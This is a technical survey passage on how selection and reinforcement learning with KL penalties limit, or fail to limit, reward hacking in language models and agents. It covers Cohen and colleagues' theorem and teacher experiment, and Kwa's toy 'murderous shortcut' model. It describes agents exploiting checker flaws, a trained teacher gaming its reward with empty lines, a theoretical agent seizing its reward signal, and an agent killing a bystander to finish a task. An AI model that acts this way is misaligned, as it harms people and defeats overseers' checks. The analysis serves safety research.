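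This works when the checker tests the property that people want. A proof checker does not test whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem. Checkers for agents usually miss even more, because they test only the result. In SWE-Marathon, the final score depends on the files an agent leaves behind, not on the commands that produced them. An agent could pass a complete set of tests and still have deleted someone's data or sent a message it should not have sent. The multiplying bound still applies to hidden harms of this kind, however good the tests are.

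Complete tests are also hard to write. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

Layers of different checks worked better in SWE-Marathon, where none of the 132 identified bypasses earned a passing score. SWE-Marathon used an adversarial agent to look for loopholes beforehand, blocked forbidden resources during the runs and kept the final tests hidden. The audit could miss exploits that left no trace, so the true number of bypasses may be higher. The agents also never received the hidden test results during a run. If a search used those results to choose among thousands of versions, they would become another proxy score, and selection would begin to favor versions that exploit flaws in the tests.

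### Scoring later, hedging and selecting less often

Postponing the judgement helps even without an exact checker. Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution once, scored the finished text and used that score to decide which partial solutions to keep. This kept a viable solution 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often than scoring the partial solutions directly with the same scorer. Selecting only among whole solutions postpones the judgement further.

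An agent can do something similar in a simulated environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) has a model predict the result of each action, so the agent can simulate several complete runs without affecting the real environment. The system then selects the run with the best predicted outcome. With GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, the success rate in the real environment rose from 52% with one simulated run to 79% with 16. With 16 runs, the maximum ratio for the simulated plan is 16, however many actions it contains. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and a plan may score well because of an error in the predictions.

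A search that has to score partial solutions can allow for the scorer's uncertainty. Joo and Klabjan assume that similar partial solutions have similar errors, and subtract the largest total error the selected set could contain. Let B be the largest error for one solution. Two nearly identical solutions can both be wrong by B in the same direction, so their penalty is 2B, while the penalty for two unrelated solutions is 1.41B.

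At depth 2 of the earlier search, the two solutions that begin with a bluff have a combined score of 1.70. Replacing one of them with the fully sound solution lowers the total to 1.65 but reduces the penalty by 0.59B, so the search keeps the sound solution if B is above about 0.085. Even then, the bluff will still rank higher if the same scorer is used to pick the final answer.

The method had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 14 of 16 comparisons. On competition problems with a budget of 64, it raised accuracy over ordinary beam search from 76.6% to 78.8% with one model and from 66.4% to 70.2% with the other. The average improvement of 17% to 35% in the abstract looks larger because it is relative and includes two contests of only 30 problems each, where one or two more correct answers change the percentage a lot.

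A search can also combine scorers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses both a score for individual steps and a longer-range score during the search, then takes a weighted vote among the final answers. This can help when the two scores fail in different places, but if both overrate bluffs, the combined score will too.

Adding randomness also makes the search depend less on the ranking. When Yu and colleagues picked partial solutions at random, favoring those with higher scores, the search kept a viable solution up to 11.8 percentage points more often. On the harder problems, choosing more uniformly usually increased the gain, which shows that the scorer's ranking was of little use there.

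The most direct remedy is to select less often. Snell and colleagues chose the search method and its settings to suit each problem's difficulty, and nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that sampling extra actions at every step helped web-browsing agents inconsistently, and recommends doing so only when the candidates disagree. If an agent chooses among four actions at ten of its 70 turns instead of at all 70, the maximum ratio falls from about 10^42 to about a million.

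*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) still samples 16 actions at every step but uses no learned score. When several candidates would change files, it favours one that resembles the others. An exploit that the model rarely proposes is unlikely to be chosen, because few other candidates resemble it. But an exploit that the model proposes most of the time would be chosen even more often than it is proposed.

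## KL penalties when language models are trained on long outputs

Search and best-of-N leave a model's weights unchanged, so stronger selection requires more samples. Reinforcement learning removes this requirement by updating the weights. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of updates, the model may write in one attempt an answer that best-of-N would have needed billions of samples to find. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the model's KL divergence from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

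### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let D(y) be the reference policy's probability of writing answer y, P(y) the trained model's probability, and U(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

(average of U under P) − β × KL(P‖D),

where β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The policy that maximizes this is

P*(y) = D(y) × e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential reweighting, the rule that soft best-of-N approximates. The proof is short, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the key step. Solving the formula for U(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

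β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the divergence in the second is zero only when P equals P*.

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If β is small, the rejected answers almost disappear, which leaves the reference policy restricted to accepted answers. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the reference policy's pass rate. If the reference policy passes 20% of the time, no answer becomes more than five times as likely. If 1% of the reference policy's accepted answers exploit a flaw in the checker, 1% of the new policy's accepted answers will too.

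When β is exactly zero, this protection disappears, and a model that passes every time with the same exploit has the same objective value as one that solves the problem. In theory, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie, but a real training run may stop long before it reaches the best policy.

When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β makes any output at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. This limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 72 billion at β = 0.04 and 10^434 at β = 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in small controlled experiments and 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics. Such recipes also rescale the rewards, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but a penalty this weak clearly does not usefully limit harm by itself.

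### Limits per token, per answer and per episode

Because the divergences of successive tokens add up, the effect of a KL limit depends on how much text it covers. This table shows the total divergence that three limits allow, in nats:

| Limit | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Answer of 20,000 tokens | Agent episode of 50 such long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats per token | 10 | 200 | 10,000 |
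| 10 nats per answer | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| 10 nats per episode | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The episode in the last column contains a million tokens. To stay within 10 nats for the whole episode, the agent can diverge by only 0.00001 nats per token on average.

A penalty limits KL divergence less directly. The model could always copy the reference policy and incur no penalty, so the best policy's penalty never exceeds the reward it gains over the reference. If each answer earns a single reward between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy diverges from the reference by at most 10 nats per answer, regardless of the answer's length. An agent that earns such a reward after each of 50 answers can gain up to 50, so its total divergence can be up to 500 nats. More frequent rewards therefore loosen the constraint, even if β stays the same.

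Discounting can also loosen the KL penalty. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the penalty as a discounted sum of the log ratios at each step. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a nat of divergence at token 10,000 counts about 1/22,000 as much as one at the start. A limit on the discounted total would therefore barely restrict divergence near the end of a long episode.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) applies the penalty to an agent's whole output, including tool use. The tools' replies add nothing to the divergence, because a given call gets the same distribution of replies whichever policy makes it. The penalty therefore measures how much the agent's own text has changed, which may be a poor guide to how much the results have changed. For example, changing one path in a delete command may add only a fraction of a nat to the divergence but delete the wrong folder.

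A penalty at every step also needs a reference policy that behaves sensibly in every situation the agent reaches. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural networks trained to imitate experts on simulated robots failed to meet this requirement because they became overconfident in situations far from the demonstrations. If the agent's action differs from the imitator's average action by 0.5 and the imitator's standard deviation is 0.1, the difference adds 12.5 nats to the penalty. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, it adds 1,250 nats. The penalty then forces the agent to copy the imitator in the situations that the imitator's training data covers least. Using an imitator whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data fixed the problem.

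### What ten nats can buy

Restricting the reference policy to the outcomes in which an event happens makes that event certain with the smallest possible KL divergence. If the event had probability p under the reference policy, the divergence is ln(1/p), as with a quantilizer. A divergence of ten nats is therefore enough to make an event certain even if its original probability was e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

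The same budget reaches much rarer events if they don't have to become certain. Raising an event's probability from p to a costs at least

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

This table gives the rarest event that a policy could raise to a given probability, first with a budget of 10 nats and then with a cap of 22,000 on the maximum probability ratio:

| Probability after training | Original probability, 10 nats | Original probability, ratio cap of 22,000 |
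|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10^45 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10^437 | 1 in 2.2 million |

The two limits agree only in the first row, because KL divergence is an average and a rarely taken action adds little to it. The cap applies to every outcome, so expected hidden cost can rise by a factor of at most 22,000. The KL budget allows an accident that would practically never have happened to occur in one run out of ten.

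Over a long agent episode, even a small KL budget per token allows a very large total. Suppose the agent always writes one particular program of 2,000 tokens, and the reference policy gives each of those tokens a 1% chance. This adds 2,000 × ln 100, or about 9,200 nats, to the KL divergence. If the episode is a million tokens long and the agent follows the reference policy exactly everywhere else, the average is still less than 0.01 nats per token.

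A limit of 0.01 nats on every individual token would prevent this. It would allow the policy to raise a token's probability from 50% to 57%, or from 0.1% to about 0.8%. But small changes in the same direction still add up, and the total can again reach 10 nats per thousand tokens.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A policy can increase its expected reward by using its KL budget on very rare outputs if some of them receive enormous rewards by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows when this happens. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

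The construction picks a high threshold t and makes every output with a reward above t more likely by the same factor. All other outputs become slightly less likely. Suppose the reference policy exceeds any reward t above 1 with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises this probability to 1/√t:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | After | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Maximum ratio |
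|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^−12 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 nats | 10^10 |
| 10^6 | 10^−18 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 nats | 10^15 |
| 10^8 | 10^−24 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 nats | 10^20 |

As t rises, the reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy in 99.99% of runs. If the very large rewards come from errors and true quality is light-tailed, average true quality hardly changes. The result also holds for long outputs, because the divergence summed over a whole text goes to zero. A cap on the maximum ratio would rule out the construction, because the ratio keeps growing.

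With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence can bring only a small gain. The paper also proves that the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and that true quality has no upper limit.

It matters a great deal whether the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers of quality between −1 and 1 and are zero elsewhere. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, nearly all the answers with the very highest rewards are from this middle range and have large errors, so even extreme selection cannot push average quality above 1.

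To see what tails reward distributions have in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

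They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores too highly. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but that sequence had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chat model. Producing it in 1% of runs would require a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

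Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, so the construction cannot work against a checker that awards only 0 or 1. But it can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would get the same reward for a very large loss as for an even larger one.

### Over-optimization curves and what replaced them

Light tails do not prevent over-optimization, as the standard early measurements show. In 2022, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, the "gold" score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

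d(a − b × d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with different constants a and b for each method and reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results at 10 nats, or 60,000 samples.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the paper advises against using KL to compare different methods. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold score. The paper notes that this finding might depend on its training settings.

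Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 formulas did not capture. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

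σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this limit, because the data contain too little information to direct it.

Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, the useful KL budget is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer exceeds the larger budget after about 1,330 tokens. Longer answers therefore need a smaller budget per token, unless developers collect exponentially more data.

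The researchers tested how peak reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Plain ln M fitted almost as well in several cases. They tested best-of-N and exponential reweighting of samples but did not train a policy, so the law may not describe a full reinforcement learning run.

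Actual training runs still over-optimize. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward averaged 1.02 over the second half of training, while its true reward averaged 0.03. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried to prevent over-optimization using KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every coefficient tested, which agrees with the 2022 result.

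### Why guarantees for updates weaken with length

Divergence can also help keep each training update reliable. The model learning from an answer usually differs slightly from the rollout policy, the version that wrote the answer. The model's weights may have changed since then, and the text-generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much this matters. To predict how an update will change the average reward, the standard method adds up the effects of changing each token's probabilities separately. The prediction goes wrong when changes to different tokens interact. An answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens, and if no next-token distribution shifts by more than ε (in total variation distance), each pair can contribute an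 error of up to 4ε². The classical bound is therefore

error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε² ≤ T(T − 1)δ,

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. With δ = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second limit is about 1 for 100 tokens, 100 for 1,000 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. Since no average reward can change by more than 1, the bound is already useless at 100 tokens.

Li and colleagues prove tighter bounds. One grows as T^1.5 and gives 35 for 4,096 tokens. Another grows in proportion to T if the divergence of the whole answer stays fixed, and gives 4.1 under favourable assumptions. Even 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward, although they call the resulting guarantees non-vacuous. One of the assumptions is that the two policies' distributions over whole answers differ by only 5%, which alone limits the change in average reward to 0.05.

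For practical use, they propose discarding a whole answer if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead limits the incentive to change each token's probability by more than a set ratio. This limit is weak for long answers because the ratios multiply. If each of 4,096 tokens could become 1.28 times as likely, the whole answer could become about 10^439 times as likely.

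In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, discarding every answer that had a token above a threshold of 0.05 nats kept training stable, while PPO's clipping made the instability worse. That threshold is 500 times the value in the calculation above, so the experiment supports the method's stability but not its theoretical guarantee. The guarantee also requires the limit to hold for every text the model could generate, not only the sampled answers. The method is more likely to discard longer answers. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, it discards about 34% of answers with 4,096 tokens.

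Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, still decide token by token, but base each decision on an estimate of how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add that early tokens should have stricter limits because they affect everything after them. In their bound, a change at token t is weighted in proportion to T − t, where T is the output's length in tokens. In a 4,096-token output, a change at the first token therefore counts 4,095 times as much as one at the second-to-last.

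The method tightens the limits on early tokens and also limits the average divergence over every prefix of an answer. Setting the prefix limit to half the single-token limit halves the error bound, but the bound still grows with the square of the answer's length. Across the models tested, the method had the best average scores on three years of a mathematics competition. This is evidence that it improves training, though the bound is too loose to explain the improvement.

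All of these limits compare the model with a recent version of itself, so they do not restrict how far it drifts from the original reference policy over many updates. The square root of KL divergence behaves roughly like a distance, so 1,000 updates of 0.01 nats each, all in the same direction, could add up to about 10,000 nats.

### Training recipes without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no penalty to prevent this drift. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, but *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is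 unnecessary. The reward in *DAPO* depends on whether the final answer is right.

The DAPO system reached 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. But the published breakdown of this gain attributes it to other changes and doesn't test removing the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also drops the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models do the same.

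In principle, raising the success rate on a question from 1% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats over the whole answer. However, this assumes that the model can pick out the correct answers among those it would have written. A real model may first have to learn to check its work or reason for longer, which changes thousands of tokens. A KL penalty applies to all of those changes, including harmless changes of style.

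Other papers give different reasons for dropping the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty made sense for learned reward models, which are reliable only near their training data, but may be unnecessary when a program can verify answers. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. The reference policy rarely does either, so a penalty would discourage the behaviour being trained. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the second copy of the model it requires did not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used for training.

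The case for dropping the KL penalty when answers can be verified is weaker for agents, because their checkers may miss both exploits and damage done along the way. Without the penalty, the objective does not favour the reference policy's mixture of accepted answers over a mixture full of exploits that the checker also accepts.

That mixture is not always worth preserving, though. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training produced fewer exploits than filtering the reference policy's answers. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty helps only if training would otherwise produce a worse mixture than the reference policy's.

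Some training recipes keep a KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies one at every token and still improved a strong 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 75.4% to 78.2%. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end. That penalty measured divergence from the rollout policy, so it stabilized the updates without limiting how far the model could drift from its starting point over time. Zhang's method for training agents uses the same kind of penalty and needs no separate reference model.

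*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) considers alternatives to the usual KL penalty, such as forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's outputs instead of the trained model's. Forward KL discourages the model from dropping behaviors it used to have, which helps preserve variety, but it is even weaker than the usual penalty against new harms. In the earlier example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to 1% adds 0.15 nats under the usual measure and only 0.01 under forward KL.

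Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty is risky when a learned model scores the answers. Their alternative penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in the weights. They argue that sharp peaks in reward are often errors in the reward. In their experiments, the gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty for human-preference rewards, rule-based mathematics rewards and AI judges. Periodically resetting the reference policy also helped, which they attribute to the same effect. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and it does not rule out errors spread over a wide, flat region. The method also sets no limit on how much more likely a rare output can become.

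## An agent held close to an imitator for its whole lifetime

Per-token penalties and per-update limits allow a large total divergence over a long lifetime. A designer could instead set one limit on the agent's total lifetime divergence from a policy that predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse this design in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They prove that it can fail even when the agent obeys the limit exactly, because a careful predictor of people has to assign some probability to things that people never do. A conference version followed (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

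### What a Bayesian imitator has to allow

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how people choose actions and gives each one a prior weight. Whenever it sees a person act, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The paper uses an idealized version, Solomonoff induction, in which the list contains every computer program that makes such predictions. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

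Suppose one program predicts people very well. A variant of it predicts the same behaviour until the first time it snows in July, and permanent silence after that. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the variant starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until it snows in July, so no amount of data from before then changes the ratio of their weights. Every other program on the list has a similar variant. When it does snow in July, the imitator must therefore give permanent silence a probability of at least about one in a billion, even though no person has ever reacted to snow that way.

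An agent that goes silent pays for this small probability only once. Suppose that, apart from these variants, the imitator expects a person to stay silent on one turn in eight, independently each time, and that this is how people really behave. The table gives the divergence that a silent agent builds up:

| Silent turns in a row | Divergence from people | Divergence from the imitator |
|---|---|---|
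| 5 | 10.4 nats | 10.4 nats |
| 10 | 20.8 nats | 20.1 nats |
| 20 | 41.6 nats | 20.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 2,079 nats | 20.8 nats |

The last column stops rising because the imitator updates on the agent's own silence as if it were evidence about people. After 20 silent turns, the "permanent silence" variants have nearly all the weight, so the imitator assigns a high probability to another silent turn. The divergence from people continues to compound, but it no longer counts toward the agent's limit.

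### The theorem

The general result replaces silence with whatever policy earns the most reward. Let U be the agent's utility function, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let v be a target just below the highest expected utility the agent could reach. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. The proof has four steps.

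1. Write a program that searches through policies until it finds one whose expected utility exceeds v. Call that policy π*. The search needs U, a number that tells it when to stop, and some general-purpose code.
2. For every hypothesis on the imitator's list, build a variant that agrees with it until E happens and follows π* afterwards. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(stopping number) + d, and d is the length of the general-purpose code.
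3. Each variant has made the same predictions as its original so far, so it still has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Together, the variants have at least 2^−Δ of all the weight.
4. After E, all the variants predict π*. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it.

The log ratio between π* and the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, so the KL divergence is at most 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem gives a looser limit because it divides by log 2 where the proof would multiply. The limit doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes after switching, except to the extent that U needs a longer description for a longer lifetime.

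The proof limits every probability ratio between π* and the imitator to at most 2^Δ, not only the average. Replacing the KL limit with the quantilizer's stricter cap would therefore not solve the problem. A quantilizer that used this imitator as its base policy would still have its cost bound, but relative to the imitator's hidden cost, which can be much higher than that of the people it imitates.

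The size of Δ depends on K(U), the number of bits needed to write down the stopping number, and d. If the utility is the sum of the rewards, K(U) is very small. The stopping number is v times the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Adjusting v slightly can make this product a round number, which takes few bits to write down. For a history with a probability of 2^−1,000,000, about 40 bits are enough to come within a percent or two of the best utility. Cohen and colleagues call d small, since it covers a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

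Even a short program of that kind could take several hundred bits, however. At Δ = 500, the theorem shows that the switch needs at most 347 nats. It may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime limit of 10 nats would fail. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, by contrast, permits 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which is enough for the switch 28 times over.

If its task isn't urgent, the agent can also begin by copying the imitator exactly, which uses up none of its allowed divergence. It can then wait for a simple, unprecedented event and start acting differently.

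The theorem shows that a policy can earn nearly the highest reward while staying close to the imitator. That such a policy would be harmful is a separate assumption. The paper considers an agent that receives its reward as a signal from the world and could keep that signal at its maximum permanently only by seizing control of it and stopping people from interfering. If the best policy for some reward is harmless, an agent does no damage by reaching it while staying close to the imitator.

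### Why more training data hardly helps

An agent can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people it imitates, partly because training an imitator minimizes forward KL, which barely penalizes new behaviour. If people never press a certain button and the imitator gives pressing it a 1% chance, the penalty is only 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitator perfectly, yet its divergence from people is infinite.

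More data reduces this kind of error in familiar situations. In the theorem, though, the amount of data matters mainly through K(E), because a longer record already contains more of the simple events, so events that are still new tend to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life.

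The growth is extremely slow. "This is step number t" is always a new event, and describing it takes at most about log2 t + 2 log2 log2 t bits, plus a constant. Going from a million steps to a billion raises this from 29 bits to 40, so the switch takes only about 8 nats more. The paper proves the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because some very round number of steps always lies ahead. A real agent may never reach that step, so the 8-nat figure is more relevant. The paper's practical parallel is self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

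### Why not total variation distance

Total variation distance, an obvious alternative to KL divergence, is a worse measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. An agent that has to stay within 0.05 of the base policy can do anything in 5% of its runs, including things that the base policy never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. It moves 5% of the probability from poorly rewarded behaviour to the best-rewarded behaviour. This happens even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. With a perfect copy, a KL limit at least excludes everything the person would never do, because giving any such action positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

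A tight KL limit also limits total variation, but not the other way round. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies to language models, no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, while at 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which is no restriction. According to the same paper, the guarantee covers only the prompts where the divergence was measured. A small divergence on training prompts, measured with a safety instruction in place, does not limit how often the model gives unsafe replies in ordinary chat.

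### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model used without further training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. Each time the student finished a reply, a small sentiment classifier rated how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Rewards were not discounted, so more replies meant more reward.

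The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built the limit into the network. At each token, the agent chose what share of its remaining KL budget to use, and the network mixed the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match that share. The log ratio of the token it actually wrote was then subtracted from the budget. During the first half of the six million training steps, the budget rose gradually from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode. The researchers did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

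The agents learned to send empty lines. When the teacher's line is empty, the student tends to answer with an empty line too, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty lines are short, so many fit into one episode. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines, and later ones used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which again used up budget roughly once. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent only partly managed to keep the conversation empty, though it used nearly all its budget trying.

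GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. These are the percentages of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agent still left about the same share of its lines empty, and the 20-nat agent left more of them empty, since a longer episode has more tokens after the switch. The researchers conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

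Ten nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model of people, as the theory predicts, but nobody measured this. Mixtral's training data presumably includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts from the web, so empty lines may be more common there than in real teaching.

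The experiment supports the claims that staying close to an imitator still allows simple behaviour that people don't show, and that reinforcement learning finds it. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test whether policies are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) give another reason to expect simple behaviour that adds little KL divergence. They found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They present this as an advantage, because the model forgets less of what it knew. But if the solution with the smallest divergence is an exploit, the same tendency would favour it.

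### A shortcut that makes every later step cheaper

Continuing the teacher's silence added little divergence from the imitator because the imitator adapted to the silence. *The murderous shortcut* (2024), a toy model by Thomas Kwa, has the same pattern of one large divergence followed by small ones, but its base policy is fixed and fully known. An agent must build a tower by placing N bricks in N steps while a person stands by. At each step the base policy places a normal brick with probability 1/4 or a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability p = 10^−20, it presses a button that kills the person and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing, and the tower fails. Training for capability then restricts the agent to runs that finish the tower, as a quantilizer would.

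If wobbly bricks are acceptable, murder brings little advantage. A step succeeds with probability 1/2 without it and 1/2 + p with it, so the chance that a finished tower involved no murder is

1/(1 + 2p)^N.

This falls below one half only after about 3.5 × 10^19 steps.

Now suppose that the person is clumsy and will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Without murder, every brick has to be normal, which has probability (1/4)^N. If the first murder happens at step k, the bricks before it have to be normal, but afterwards any brick will do. That has probability

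(1/4)^(k−1) × p × (1/2 + p)^(N−k).

Adding this up over all k and dividing by (1/4)^N gives the odds of murder in a finished tower:

4p × ((2 + 4p)^N − 1)/(1 + 4p), or roughly 4p × 2^N.

The odds of the murder route relative to the ordinary one double with every brick. The ordinary route takes two bits per brick, because only one action in four will do. The murder takes 66.4 bits, but each later brick then takes only one.

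| Bricks | Ordinary route | Murder at the first step | Chance of murder in a finished tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 bits | 115.4 bits | 0.005% |
| 65 | 130 bits | 130.4 bits | 60% |
| 75 | 150 bits | 140.4 bits | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 1,065.4 bits | almost 100% |

To protect the person for 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2^−1000. The result is similar if the person knocks the tower over only some of the time, if the agent can press the button only on its first turn, or if the task is a maze with a shortcut that requires murder and halves the distance.

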